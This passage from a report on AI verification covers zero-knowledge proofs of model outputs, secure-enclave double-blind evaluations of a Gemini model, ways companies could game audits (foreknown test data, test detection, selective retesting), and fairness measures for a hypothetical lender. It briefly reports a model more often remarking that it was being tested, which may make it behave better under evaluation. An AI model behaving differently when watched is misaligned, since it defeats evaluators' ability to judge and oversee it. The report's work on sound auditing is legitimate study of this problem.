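The company could prove a random sample of its replies instead. Proving 1 per cent of them would add roughly 70 to 95 per cent to its computing bill, and the risk of detection would still be high. A company that used a cheaper model for a tenth of its replies would have a 0.9<sup>100</sup> chance, or about 0.003 per cent, of escaping detection in 100 random checks. The company must not know which replies it will have to prove until it has sent them. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe a design that ensures this by linking all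 the replies in a chain of hashes, so that the company cannot rewrite them afterwards.

FlashProve could help regulators as well as customers. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, says one intended use is enforcing a rule that companies serve only approved models. An embedded evaluator could use FlashProve to confirm that customers get the model the evaluator tested.

Sable costs more, at 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request, but each proof covers more. By default, FlashProve checks only that one token is the most likely continuation of up to 1,024 preceding tokens. It does not check the random choices that most chatbots make between likely words, or detect when the company has cut a reply short. Sable checks every token, the random choices and the point at which the reply ends. These comparisons come from Solberg, who built Sable. Its main defect, which he concedes, is that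 it is not zero knowledge. He estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights. A popular service could produce that many within hours, so Sable in its present form suits models whose weights are already public.

For an audit of a hidden language model, *zkLLMPoT* (2026) is a closer match. The company commits to its model, the auditor chooses test passages, and the company proves how the model performs on them. Committing to the weights of a 13-billion-parameter model took roughly half an hour. The proof for one 512-token passage took 131 seconds, although it covers only some of the model's operations. At that rate, 1,000 passages would take one processor a day and a half, which is practical for an annual audit.

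### The model in the proof and the model in use

All these language-model systems prove the computation of a whole-number version of the model. Companies normally serve models in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds fractions during the calculation, so the result can depend on the order in which the chip adds them. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that the proof therefore covers a stand-in for the model the company serves. The two may choose different words, in which case an honest company cannot prove the answer it gave.

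Solberg found that Sable's whole-number model and the original disagreed on the most likely token at 13.7 per cent of positions in a standard text. For FlashProve, the two versions disagreed at 6.8 and 9.4 per cent of positions in two sets of texts. A company can avoid this mismatch by serving the whole-number version, but it then loses some accuracy. With Sable, the loss was under two percentage points on two tests of knowledge and arithmetic for the two models that Solberg tested.

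Song would instead leave the service unchanged and prove that randomly chosen parts of the real calculation are correct within normal rounding. This has worked on much smaller models, and one proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds. The default settings are also loose enough that a company could skip just under half of the computation on every reply and still pass. Stricter settings need more samples and more computation. Song also points out that systems that sometimes fail to prove an honest answer can leak information. Each failure depends on the model's hidden values, so someone who collected enough failures could learn about those values.

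The lender can largely avoid this conflict. Its model is small and could use whole-number arithmetic from the start, so the model in the proof would be exactly the one used to decide on loans.

A mistake in the checking software could let a false proof through, and a mistake in the proving software could leak a lender's or AI company's model weights. FlashProve's designers proved the protocol's three properties in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and wrote one version of the checking software in it. But Pogorelec notes that the designers do not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the fast code all match.

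### Certified models that fail on fresh data

The proof in step 3 of the lender's audit covers 20,000 particular applications. If the lender knew those applications before it committed to its model, the proof could be valid and still give almost no evidence of how the model treats other people.

In July 2026 Luck and colleagues showed that a company that knew the audit data in advance could certify a model as more than 99 per cent accurate, even though it was right less than 30 per cent of the time on fresh data of the same kind. They also produced misleading certificates of fairness and privacy protection. For accuracy and fairness, knowing a small fraction of the audit data could be enough, and standard statistical comparisons of the training and audit data did not reveal the deception.

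They then examined nine published schemes for certifying hidden models and found six at least partly exposed. Three of the six had no protection. The papers on the other three omitted details needed for a firm verdict, but they described using public datasets, which would make the schemes vulnerable. The cryptography in these schemes is sound, but it proves only that a property holds for the audit set, whereas a regulator wants to know whether it holds for later applicants.

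The remedy is to test the model on data independent of both the model and its training data. Luck and colleagues prove that a certificate then carries over to new cases from the same population, within a small error that the auditor can calculate. The lender must commit to the model before the auditor draws the data. A model that is right 30 per cent of the time then has a probability of 0.3<sup>20</sup>, about 1 in 29 billion, of getting all 20 fresh cases right. If the lender sees the data first, it can choose a model to suit them, and the calculation no longer applies.

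The auditor also cannot reuse the data, because the lender learns them during the audit. A lender that retrains its model every month would need a new commitment and another 20,000 unseen applications each time, and a small lender may not receive that many. The auditor cannot use applications from the lender's own files, because the lender has already seen them.

Another possibility is to keep measuring after the audit. Three of the nine schemes withstood the attack, and two of those continue checking while the model is in use. The lender would then prove the approval gap among the applicants it has actually judged, who are the people the regulator cares about. But some applicants will already have been harmed by the time a problem shows up.

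### How much testing the auditor can hand over

*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, September 2026) showed that even a well-designed exchange with the lender usually cannot reduce the amount of fresh data an auditor needs, but it can save her most of the work of judging the model's answers.

Suppose a company claims that its chatbot gives harmless answers 95 per cent of the time, and the auditor wants to catch an exaggeration of *g* = 1 percentage point. In the simplest method, she collects on the order of 1/*g*<sup>2</sup> fresh questions, here about 10,000. The company scores the chatbot's answer to each one and sends her the scores. She then scores a few hundred randomly chosen answers herself and looks for any scores that differ from the company's.

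Three hundred random checks are enough because the company must falsify at least one score in a hundred to raise the average by one point. The chance that the checks miss every false score is then 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5 per cent. Without the company's help, she would have to score all 10,000. Couteau and colleagues prove that the number of fresh questions cannot be reduced in the same way unless the true share is close to 0 or 100 per cent, no matter how many rounds the two sides exchange.

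The saving is largest when scoring is expensive, such as when doctors have to read each answer. The more elaborate protocols still work when people disagree about what counts as harmless, as long as *g* is more than twice the average difference between the company's scores and the auditor's. If their scores differ by half a point on average, the auditor cannot detect an exaggeration of one point.

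The two sides could also reduce the work of obtaining questions by generating them with an agreed program and random numbers that neither controls, such as lottery results. But the result would describe how the chatbot handles synthetic questions, which may differ from the ones customers ask.

These protocols reveal more about the model than zero-knowledge proofs do, because the auditor sees some of its answers. They also assume that the company does not learn the questions in advance or change the model during the audit, so they need a commitment or some other safeguard against swapping the model.

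### What the lender still controls

Even with fresh data and a sealed model, the lender supplies some of the facts in each decision. The proof in step 5 shows that the certified model refuses an applicant with a certain income and repayment history, but not that those details are correct. The applicant can check what she typed into the form, but the lender may have added records from a credit agency, and she needs to see those to tell whether the model used accurate information about her.

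The lender may also make decisions outside the model. An employee could overrule it, or a website could discourage some people from applying. An applicant whose decision was overruled could discover that it lacked a valid proof, if she knew to look for one. Someone who never applied would have nothing to check and would not be counted in the approval gap. The audit also does not establish who chose the four-point limit.

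## Testing a hidden model with hidden questions in secure enclaves

In the lender's zero-knowledge audit, the model stayed hidden, but the lender saw the auditor's 20,000 applications, so the auditor could not use them again. A secure enclave can hide both. It is a protected part of a processor whose contents the machine's operator should not be able to read. The model runs on the applications inside the enclave, and only the agreed result comes out.

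### Secrets on both sides

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) uses sets to define the problem. The model owner M has private information *P*<sub>M</sub> that it wants to keep from the evaluator E, and it requires information *R*<sub>M</sub> from the evaluator. The evaluator likewise has private information *P*<sub>E</sub> and requires information *R*<sub>E</sub> from the owner. If *P*<sub>M</sub> and *R*<sub>E</sub> overlap, the evaluator needs something the owner wants to hide. If *P*<sub>E</sub> and *R*<sub>M</sub> also overlap, there is a *mutual privacy problem*.

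The evaluator's secrets are mainly its questions and its scoring method. A company that sees the questions may train on them, even by accident. Some questions, such as those about cyberattacks, are also dangerous in themselves. A company can cheat even if it knows only the scoring method. If the lender knew that the auditor would count only how many creditworthy women it approved, it could pass by approving almost everyone.

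Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Software in some Volkswagen cars detected the official test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and made the pollution controls less effective the rest of the time. Volkswagen could hardly have written it without knowing the test in detail. An AI company could cheat more easily, because it runs the model itself and usually knows when it is being tested.

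The owner has a reason to watch the evaluator, which is to make sure the evaluator keeps to the agreed limits and protects what it learns. But watching can reveal the evaluator's questions. Bucknall and colleagues point out that two early proposals for zero-knowledge audits let the owner see the whole audit.

Evaluators usually send their questions to the company's own servers and rely on its promise not to keep them. The designers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, did not trust such promises enough to send their fully private questions, so they tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set. According to *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026), the security company Dragos reported evidence in November 2026 of privacy failures at several companies that run models for customers, including on requests marked for no retention.

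The evaluator could avoid this risk by running the model on its own machines, but it would need the weights. Trask, Messing and colleagues know of no leading company that has given an outside evaluator its unencrypted weights to protect a benchmark (*Double Blind Evals*, 2026).

Hiding the test from the company limits how much it can help the evaluators. After the group now called METR audited one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their methods. Bucknall and colleagues would rather give evaluators more access to the model and more information about it. Evaluators might then spend time rediscovering what the company already knows, but Bucknall and colleagues think independence may be worth the extra time.

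### How the hardware vouches for the code

The chip maker builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The maker publishes certificates that let anyone check whether a signature came from a genuine chip. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate, temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so a cloud company employee who read that memory would see only scrambled data.

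The signing key lets the chip produce an *attestation*, a signed statement of exactly which code is running in the enclave. As the software loads, each layer hashes the next before handing over control, and the chip signs the hashes. The auditor supplies a fresh random number for the chip to include, so nobody can pass off an old statement as a new one.

A hash is meaningful only if the auditor knows which code produced it. Developers can solve this with reproducible builds, so anyone who compiles the published source code gets an identical file and therefore the same hash. The auditor can compile the code herself or rely on others who have. One honest person can expose a substitution by publishing a hash that doesn't match.

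As described so far, this protects one customer from a cloud company. Trask and colleagues extend it to two parties who distrust each other, and illustrate it with a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. The millionaires agree on a short open-source program, check the attestation that an enclave is running it, and send in their balances. The program outputs which one is richer and deletes everything else.

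The lender and the auditor could use a similar program to count approvals. Testing a large AI model is harder because the code can be secret too. The company's code for running the model may reveal the model's design, and the evaluator's code may reveal its scoring method. Neither party wants to show its code, but each needs to know that the other's code will not leak its secrets.

Trask and colleagues rely on the fact that even secret code consists of elementary operations that are not secret, such as adding two arrays of numbers. Each side may black out parts of its code. A program then checks that the hidden parts use only operations from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The other side can therefore approve code it cannot fully read.

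### An evaluation from start to finish

PySyft, open-source software from the non-profit organisation OpenMined, manages the exchange. An evaluation goes as follows:

1. The company and the evaluator agree on a test, and one of them rents and starts the enclave. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
2. Each side requests an attestation and checks it.
3. If their programs have to work together closely, each side can upload a mock model or mock questions for the other to practise on.
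4. The company uploads its weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator uploads its questions and scoring code. Both use encrypted connections.
5. Each side reviews the other's code, including the check on any hidden parts, and approves it.
6. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to whichever side they agreed should receive it.
7. The enclave shuts down, which destroys its memory key.

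Tinfoil (2026), which sells such technology, describes a similar design called a "verifiable clean room". It adds that even the size of the weights file can be sensitive.

For the lender, the agreed result could be just two approval rates. The lender would never see the 20,000 applications, so the auditor could reuse them whenever the lender retrained its model. This would suit small lenders with few new applicants.

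### From public stand-ins to a secret model

OpenMined first tried the method in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a small test that used GPT-2, an open model from 2019, in place of Anthropic's own model. The questions were five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset. Loading the material and running the test took 1 minute 11 seconds, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*. The trial showed that the parts worked together, but neither side had a real secret to protect. The evaluators could also see the model's architecture, which a company would normally want to hide.

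*Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a research prototype that runs on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. Its attestation covers the firmware and the basic software image, so auditors can reject versions with known flaws. Nitro Enclaves do not include AI chips, so the prototype can only run small models. The same protocol could work with protected AI chips such as NVIDIA's H100, but at the time it could not split a model across several of them.

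The first tests with real secrets on both sides took place in the summer of 2026, and Google DeepMind and its partners announced them on 27 August. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes how the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit led by Miles Brundage, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite first, followed by the Singapore AI Safety Institute.

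AVERI used questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The questions came from a reserve that no model had ever processed, and covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. The Singapore institute wrote its own questions to test whether the model would produce content harmful in Singapore's context. The system ran on Google Cloud, on a machine with Intel's memory encryption and a single H100 GPU.

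AVERI received Gemini's encrypted answers, decrypted them and had its own staff grade them. It then gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures, according to MINT Research. Nobody has published a safety score, and Trask and colleagues do not report the number of questions or the cost. AVERI took no payment for the work, though it accepts free use of models from several AI companies, including Google DeepMind.

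Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at less than 5 per cent, a figure they take from NVIDIA's 2023 measurements of the H100 rather than from the pilots. They found that the main burden fell on the lawyers who had to draft agreements and the engineers who had to review code.

The public therefore learned nothing about how safe Gemini is. The pilots are still important evidence against premise 2, that verification requires disclosing technical internals, because AVERI tested a secret model without receiving its weights. But Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the cheapest model in a family more than a year old. A company might be less willing to have its newest model tested this way, and that model might not fit on one chip.

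### What AVERI still had to trust

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, the announcement by Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), states that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts." The technical report, which all three also co-authored, supports a weaker claim.

AVERI could not inspect all the code or confirm that the hidden parts used only permitted operations, because Gemini used some of Google's own components and replacing them all with open-source ones would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement. The uninspected code might, in principle, record the questions or apply a safety filter that ordinary customers do not get. There is no sign that Google did either, but AVERI had to trust Google on something the method should have let it check.

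The conflict between secrecy and verification thus remained, but on a smaller scale. Google did not have to disclose its weights, but it would have had to disclose more of its code, or rewrite it, to prove that the code would keep AVERI's questions secret.

Google also ran the cloud. Trask and colleagues argue that an enclave is secure unless the cloud company and the chip maker collude, so customers can rely on it when those companies have little reason to collude. This reasoning works best when the cloud company has no interest in the test, but Google was the company under test, and its own services signed and verified the attestation report. Outsiders also could not fully reproduce the operating system, because each build includes private signing keys.

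Intel and NVIDIA made the protected chips, so Google could not simply read the enclave's memory. A cloud that belonged to neither side, like Microsoft's Azure in the 2024 trial, would still have been better for AVERI. But Google would then have had to send Gemini's weights to a competitor's data centre and rely on the same hardware to protect them.

Both sides have to trust the chip maker, whoever owns the cloud. The lowest layers of its software are closed, and anyone who obtained its certification keys could make a fake enclave look genuine. Trask and colleagues are somewhat reassured that these layers are identical for every user, because this makes it hard for a cloud operator to target one evaluator. Researchers have also published several attacks that break the protection of particular enclaves, so auditors need to keep track of which versions are still safe.

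Attestation identifies the approved code but does not show that it is good, so somebody still has to read it and look for flaws. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a case from November in which the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who used them. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests on to many providers, then disconnected three of them, apparently including Phala, which runs all its models in enclaves. The disconnection does not show how any prompt leaked, but it is a reason not to assume that prompts sent to an enclave are safe.

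### Enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs

Enclaves are far faster than zero-knowledge proofs but require more trust. The figures for proofs in this table come from FlashProve, Anthropic's system for proving a language model's answers:

| | Secure enclave | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | Under 5 per cent | 72 to 94 times the work of producing the answers |
| Example | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, size undisclosed | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters |
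| Does the model owner see the questions? | No, if the code is sound | Yes |
| What the auditor relies on | The chip maker, the cloud operator and the approved code | Cryptographic assumptions and the checking software |
| Who can check the result later? | Anyone who trusts the hardware, if the parties publish the attestation | Anyone who has the proof |

A test that takes 100 minutes on an ordinary chip takes less than 105 in an enclave. Proving the same answers would take five to six and a half days of processor time. An enclave is therefore more practical for testing a large language model on thousands of questions.

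Anyone who stole a chip maker's keys could forge attestations for any number of enclaves, and the auditor might not notice. With zero-knowledge proofs, at least in systems based on hashes, no one holds such a master key. This difference matters most when a powerful government or the chip maker itself has a stake in the result.

*Private, Verifiable, and Auditable AI Systems* (South, 2025) treats proofs and protected hardware as tools to combine. In the lender's case, the enclave could check that the uploaded weights match the lender's published commitment before running the auditor's secret applications. The auditor could reuse the applications because they would stay secret, and proofs based on the same commitment would show that the audited model made the lender's real decisions.

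### What a hidden test cannot show

Without such a link, a good score in an enclave is weak evidence about the model that customers use. An attestation identifies the software but not the weights, which are loaded later as data. The approved code would have to compute a hash of the weights, and the company's public service would have to provide a matching hash. Trask and colleagues describe no such comparison for Gemini. The comparison may become easier if companies also serve their customers from enclaves. According to Miller, OpenAI said in November that it was testing this. Public logs of attestations could let auditors check later which code had run on a given day.

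Secret questions also do not stop a company from taking a test repeatedly. Before it released Llama 4, Meta tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, and published only the best result. Suppose the lender's true approval gap is exactly four percentage points, and it passes if the measured gap between 10,000 men and 10,000 women is at most 2.6 points. Its chance of passing one audit by luck is about 2.2 per cent. If it could take 27 audits with different applicants and report only the best, its chance would be about 45 per cent. The auditor therefore needs to count and publish every attempt.

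An enclave hides the questions from the company but not from the model, which has to read them. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. The Information reports that Anthropic's Mythos model more often mentioned that it was being tested than earlier Claude models did. Encryption cannot reduce this problem, but making the questions resemble ordinary requests may help.

The agreed code also limits what the evaluator can discover. A benchmark suits an enclave because the evaluator can write every question in advance. An evaluator who finds something odd may need the company's approval to run new code that follows it up. She also cannot interview staff or read internal messages, which an evaluator working inside the company might be able to do.

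Keeping the questions secret also does not make them good. AVERI's questions can show whether Gemini helps with certain dangerous requests, but not whether it gives accurate medical advice or treats loan applicants fairly. Outsiders cannot judge questions they are not allowed to see. Bucknall and colleagues accept that this is a serious objection. They suggest that an independent body could accredit evaluators, and that the strictest secrecy could be reserved for subjects such as national security.

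*Audit Cards* (2025) argues that even rigorous tests offer little insight if evaluators report them selectively or without context. It proposes that every audit report state who the auditor was, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, what protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. AVERI and its partners have published much of this information for the Gemini pilot, but not the result. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, likewise advises evaluators to give readers enough information to understand and trust their findings. It is part of a series by an international network that includes the Singapore institute.

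Evaluators could publish more without revealing questions still in use. The enclave could sign the score together with hashes of the model and the questions, so that neither side could later change any of them without being detected. MLCommons, which already replaces its AILuminate questions from time to time, could publish each set after retiring it. Anyone could then check the questions against the signed hash and judge whether they were worth asking.

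## What accountability still requires after verification

Suppose the lender's audit produces a valid zero-knowledge proof that the approval gap between men and women is at most four percentage points. The refused applicant also has a proof that the certified model made her decision. The lender has now provided the verification that accountability requires under premise 1, but the applicant may still have nobody to complain to.

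### An actor, a forum and consequences

The definition of accountability used so far comes from Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*. He calls whoever must explain its conduct the *actor*, and whoever can question and judge it the *forum*. The forum may be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a professional association or a journalist. Bovens developed the definition to study EU institutions, and writers on AI have since adopted it, including Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*

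A proof that anyone can download is not enough for accountability in this sense, because no particular forum has to examine it. The actor must also feel obliged to give an account. Bovens allows that this obligation can be informal or even self-imposed, as with a voluntary audit, but a lender that is free to stop the audits after a bad result is hardly obliged to give an account.

For the lender, the proof supplies only part of each element:

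| Element | What the proof supplies | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | A link between each decision and the lender's sealed model | Who at the lender has to answer for the model |
| Forum | A file that anyone can check | Who has a duty to check it and the authority to respond |
| Explanation and justification | One established fact, the limit on the gap | Why the lender uses this rule and accepts this gap |
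| Questions | The answer to one question, fixed in advance | Any follow-up question |
| Judgement | Reliable evidence | Whether a four-point gap is acceptable |
| Consequences | Nothing | What happens to the lender, and what the applicant gets, if the judgement goes against the lender |

### From a moral demand to an exact statement

Most people would accept that a lender should not discriminate against women. But before anyone can prove that a lender complies, somebody has to decide what counts as discrimination.

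One decision is whether the rule being verified concerns the model's inputs or its results. US lawyers distinguish *disparate treatment*, which means deciding on the basis of a protected characteristic such as sex, from *disparate impact*, which means causing worse results for a protected group without a business justification. A model can comply with a ban on disparate treatment and still violate a ban on disparate impact.

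Another decision is which groups to compare. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside suppliers about how US lenders test for discrimination. One engineer said lenders mostly tested for race and sex because regulators seemed satisfied with that, although the law protects other characteristics too. Many lenders estimate applicants' race from surname and address instead of asking for it. A cryptographic proof of the approval gap between racial groups could therefore be valid and still depend on estimates of who belongs to which group.

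Even calculating the gap between two groups involves a choice. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that measuring the gap as a difference or as a ratio can determine whether a test detects possible discrimination. If a lender approves 62 per cent of men and 58 per cent of women, the difference is four percentage points and the women's rate is 94 per cent of the men's. If it approves 6 per cent of men and 2 per cent of women, the difference is still four points, but the women's rate is only 33 per cent of the men's. Two common rules of thumb are that the lower rate should be at least 80 per cent of the higher one, and that the two should differ by at most ten points. The second lender passes the ten-point rule but badly fails the 80 per cent rule.

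None of these choices is purely technical. Lechterman (2021) argues in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* that accountability is mainly a way to verify compliance with principles people have already settled, and that a theory of accountability cannot supply those principles. His example is a credit-rating algorithm whose designers want to widen access to credit. The algorithm may do this and also reduce defaults, yet still treat some people unfairly. Whether it is a success depends on how much weight someone gives to intentions, actions and results.

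### The conflict between fairness measures

Reasonable measures of fairness can also contradict one another. Suppose that two groups, A and B, each have 1,000 applicants. In group A, 500 would repay a loan, but in group B only 200 would. The lender's model sorts them as follows:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 400 | 160 |
| Approved, would default | 100 | 40 |
| Refused, would have repaid | 100 | 40 |
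| Refused, would have defaulted | 400 | 760 |
| **Share approved among those who would repay** | **80%** | **80%** |
| **Share who would repay among those approved** | **80%** | **80%** |
| **Share approved among those who would default** | **20%** | **5%** |
| **Share approved overall** | **50%** | **20%** |

The lender can truthfully report that, in both groups, creditworthy people have the same chance of a loan and approvals are equally reliable, but a critic can also correctly point out that applicants who would default are four times as likely to get a loan if they belong to group A, and that the demographic parity gap is 30 points.

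The lender cannot remove the conflict by writing better software, unless the software predicts perfectly. Let *p* be the share of a group who would repay, *s* the share of those people whom the model approves, and *v* the share of approved applicants who would repay. The approved applicants who would repay make up *s* × *p* of the group. For each of them there are (1 − *v*)/*v* approved applicants who would default. Dividing by 1 − *p*, the share of the group who would default, gives the rate of wrongful approvals:

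*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *s*

The rate of wrongful approval is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20 per cent, for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5 per cent, for group B. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) derived the equation for tools that predict reoffending, to explain the dispute over COMPAS. If *s* and *v* are the same in both groups but *p* differs, the rates of wrongful approval must also differ, unless the model approves nobody or makes no wrongful approvals.

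The lender could equalise a different pair of figures, but somebody would be worse off. If it raised wrongful approvals in group B to 20 per cent while still approving 80 per cent of the creditworthy, it would approve 320 people in that group, half of whom would default. Equalising approval rates would be harder still. The lender could approve half of group B, which would include at least 300 people who would default, or cut group A's rate to 20 per cent, which would mean refusing at least 300 people who would have repaid.

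*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests matching the fairness measure to the decision. If a screening test leads only to a second look, the priority may be to miss an equally small share of cases in each group. If a court is deciding whether to detain someone, equal rates of wrongful detention across groups matter more. If a doctor reads a risk score and applies one threshold to everyone, the same score should mean the same risk in every group.

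In lending, there is a strong case for requiring that creditworthy applicants be refused at the same rate in every group, because wrongly refusing a loan is the most obvious harm. It is less clear who is harmed when rates of wrongful approval differ, since the group with the higher rate gets more loans that its members cannot repay, which give them money now and debts later. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against treating equal false positive rates, here the rates of wrongful approval, as a measure of fairness at all.

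That argument does not settle whether the 30-point gap in approvals is acceptable. Group B may repay less often because of low wages or past discrimination, and a lender that takes repayment rates as given will pass that disadvantage on. Lechterman asks whether AI may reproduce existing inequalities as long as it does not make them worse, or whether it should counteract them. One bank in the study by Black and colleagues in effect chose the first option. It compared its model's predictions with each group's past default rates and considered the model low-risk if the predictions would not widen the disparity. The model in the example would pass that test, because it approves exactly as many people in each group as would repay.

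### Who may choose the measure

The lender is a poor choice to select the fairness measure. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) report in *I think this is fair* that researchers have proposed 109 of them. A lender that could calculate them all privately could then prove whichever one made it look best. Lechterman warns more generally that having many competing standards lets organisations pick those that burden them least.

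US lenders already have much of this freedom. Interviewees told Black and colleagues that regulators had prescribed no particular measure or threshold, and practice varied widely. When a model shows a disparity, many lenders look for a less discriminatory alternative that performs about as well. Some remove one input at a time and retrain the model, while a few build thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest of those that perform within 1 or 2 per cent of the best. The business side usually decides how much performance to give up, and often accepts almost no loss. One interviewee described modellers who rejected an alternative that scored 0.49 on a standard measure of how well a model separates defaulters from other borrowers, because the original scored 0.5. The same lenders might let a model's performance decline by 2.5 or 5 per cent over time before retraining it.

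The auditor would have less to gain from a lenient measure, but expertise in statistics or cryptography does not entitle anyone to decide how much inequality is acceptable. *Transparency ≠ Accountability* (boyd, 2016) makes the same point about programmers, who must build some trade-off into a system even if nobody with the authority to choose has given them clear instructions.

The people a model scores have a better claim to be heard. Luo and colleagues asked 26 people without AI expertise to assess the fairness of a credit-rating model. Participants chose which characteristics mattered, picked a fairness measure for each and decided how much inequality to tolerate. They cared about many characteristics the law does not protect, used different measures for different characteristics, and generally set stricter limits than experts do. But their limits varied, and 26 people cannot represent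 everyone who applies for credit. Consultation like this can show a regulator what the usual measures leave out, but someone still has to settle the disagreements.

That leaves legislators, regulators and courts, who can at least claim public authority. In the United States they currently disagree about whether lenders can be liable for disparate impact. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page records that in April 2026 the bureau removed the "effects test" from its credit rules and declared that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise such liability. Courts have consistently found that it does, according to Black and colleagues. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and an association of community developers in Massachusetts sued on 29 October to challenge the change. New Jersey has adopted its own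 disparate-impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike it down, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). A perfect proof of the approval gap would not settle either case, because the parties disagree about whether the law should take such gaps into account.

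Even without complete agreement, a regulator could require the lender to prove several figures at once, including approval rates and the repayment record of approved applicants, and let critics argue about which matters most. Lechterman thinks formal accountability can expose egregious wrongdoing even where people disagree about principles, and that the explanations companies give can help regulators write better standards.

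### Whether the measure can stay secret

The lender and its auditor could privately agree on a fairness measure and announce only that the model had passed a fairness test. In the example with groups A and B, the same model passes two tests and fails two others, so the public would learn almost nothing from the announcement.

Trade secrecy is a weak reason to withhold the measure, because naming it reveals nothing about the model. A better reason is that the lender could adapt its model to a measure it knows, but the auditor can publish the measure and keep the test applications secret. If the measure must also stay secret during the test, the auditor can seal it beforehand and publish it afterwards.

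Keeping the test's standard permanently secret would undermine accountability. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for holding the makers and users of language-model applications to account, states that accountability exists only when five elements are present: an actor, a forum, standards, a process for explanation, and implications for the actor. A forum that does not know the standard cannot judge the lender's conduct against it, and the public cannot criticise a standard it has never seen. Accountability to the public therefore requires some transparency about the test, even if the model stays secret.

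### Reasons for the refused applicant

The applicant wants to know why the lender turned her down and what she can do about it, and she may not care about averages. The argument that this requires transparency is that the lender is accountable to her only if it explains the decision in terms she can question. She can question it only if she knows its grounds, which lie inside a model that the lender keeps secret. Lechterman writes that unintelligible decisions inhibit giving and receiving accounts, and he calls the absence of ways to appeal against automated decisions "a glaring source of injustice."

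The standard reply is that the lender can give reasons without revealing the model. Konrad and colleagues point to two existing methods. A *counterfactual explanation* names a change that would have altered the decision, much as the EU court suggested in the Dun & Bradstreet case. The lender might tell an applicant who earns $38,000 that it would have approved her at $41,000. An *adverse-action notice*, which US law requires when a lender refuses credit, gives the specific reasons for the refusal, such as too short a time in her current job. In 2022 the CFPB stated that this duty applied equally to black-box algorithms. It has since withdrawn that guidance, but the duty itself comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulation.

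A zero-knowledge proof could make a counterfactual explanation trustworthy. The lender would prove that its sealed model refuses the application at $38,000 and approves it at $41,000, with everything else unchanged. A proof of local robustness could also show that no smaller change would have been enough. The applicant could then check the reason she was given, and the lender would have revealed one point near the boundary between approval and refusal. A rival would need a great many such points to reconstruct the model.

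A true counterfactual can still mislead. A loan applicant who was refused might have succeeded with a higher income, a smaller loan, fewer debts or a different postcode, and the lender chooses which of these to mention. It has an incentive to mention income, which sounds reasonable, and to leave out the postcode, which might suggest racial bias. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring several explanations or by specifying which characteristics the lender must test. The applicant could also ask whether a particular change would have altered the decision.

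The reply therefore refutes the claim that she needs the weights or the code. It does not support the strong version of the separation claim, that accountability needs no transparency at all, because a counterfactual or a notice works only by giving her some information about how the lender judged her.

### A way to contest the decision

She might object that the lender used wrong facts, that it misapplied its rule, or that the rule itself is bad. Each objection requires something different.

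Access to her records would let a rejected loan applicant correct factual errors, and the proof shows whether the lender applied its rule. An objection to the rule itself is harder to answer. If the lender refused her because she had changed jobs recently, she may ask why moving to a better-paid job should count against her. A counterfactual explanation shows that the job change mattered, but the lender still has to justify counting it, perhaps with evidence that people who change jobs default more often.

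Under the EU's 2023 consumer credit directive, applicants can request human intervention when a lender uses automated processing to assess their creditworthiness. According to Guillem Izquierdo in *Los derechos del consumidor*, this includes the right to receive a clear explanation, express their point of view, and request a review of the assessment and its outcome. In Lawplayer's copy of the directive, the explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing.

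A right to ask for a review is valuable only if the reviewer can change the result. An employee who sees the same score and has no authority to depart from it will repeat the refusal. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) describes contestation as people affected by AI trying to act as a forum, and finds that organisations may comply, negotiate a partial change, deflect responsibility or refuse. A lender could deflect by blaming the company that supplied its model. The proof would not help the applicant in that case, because it identifies the model but not the person who must answer for it.

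### The open-box fallacy

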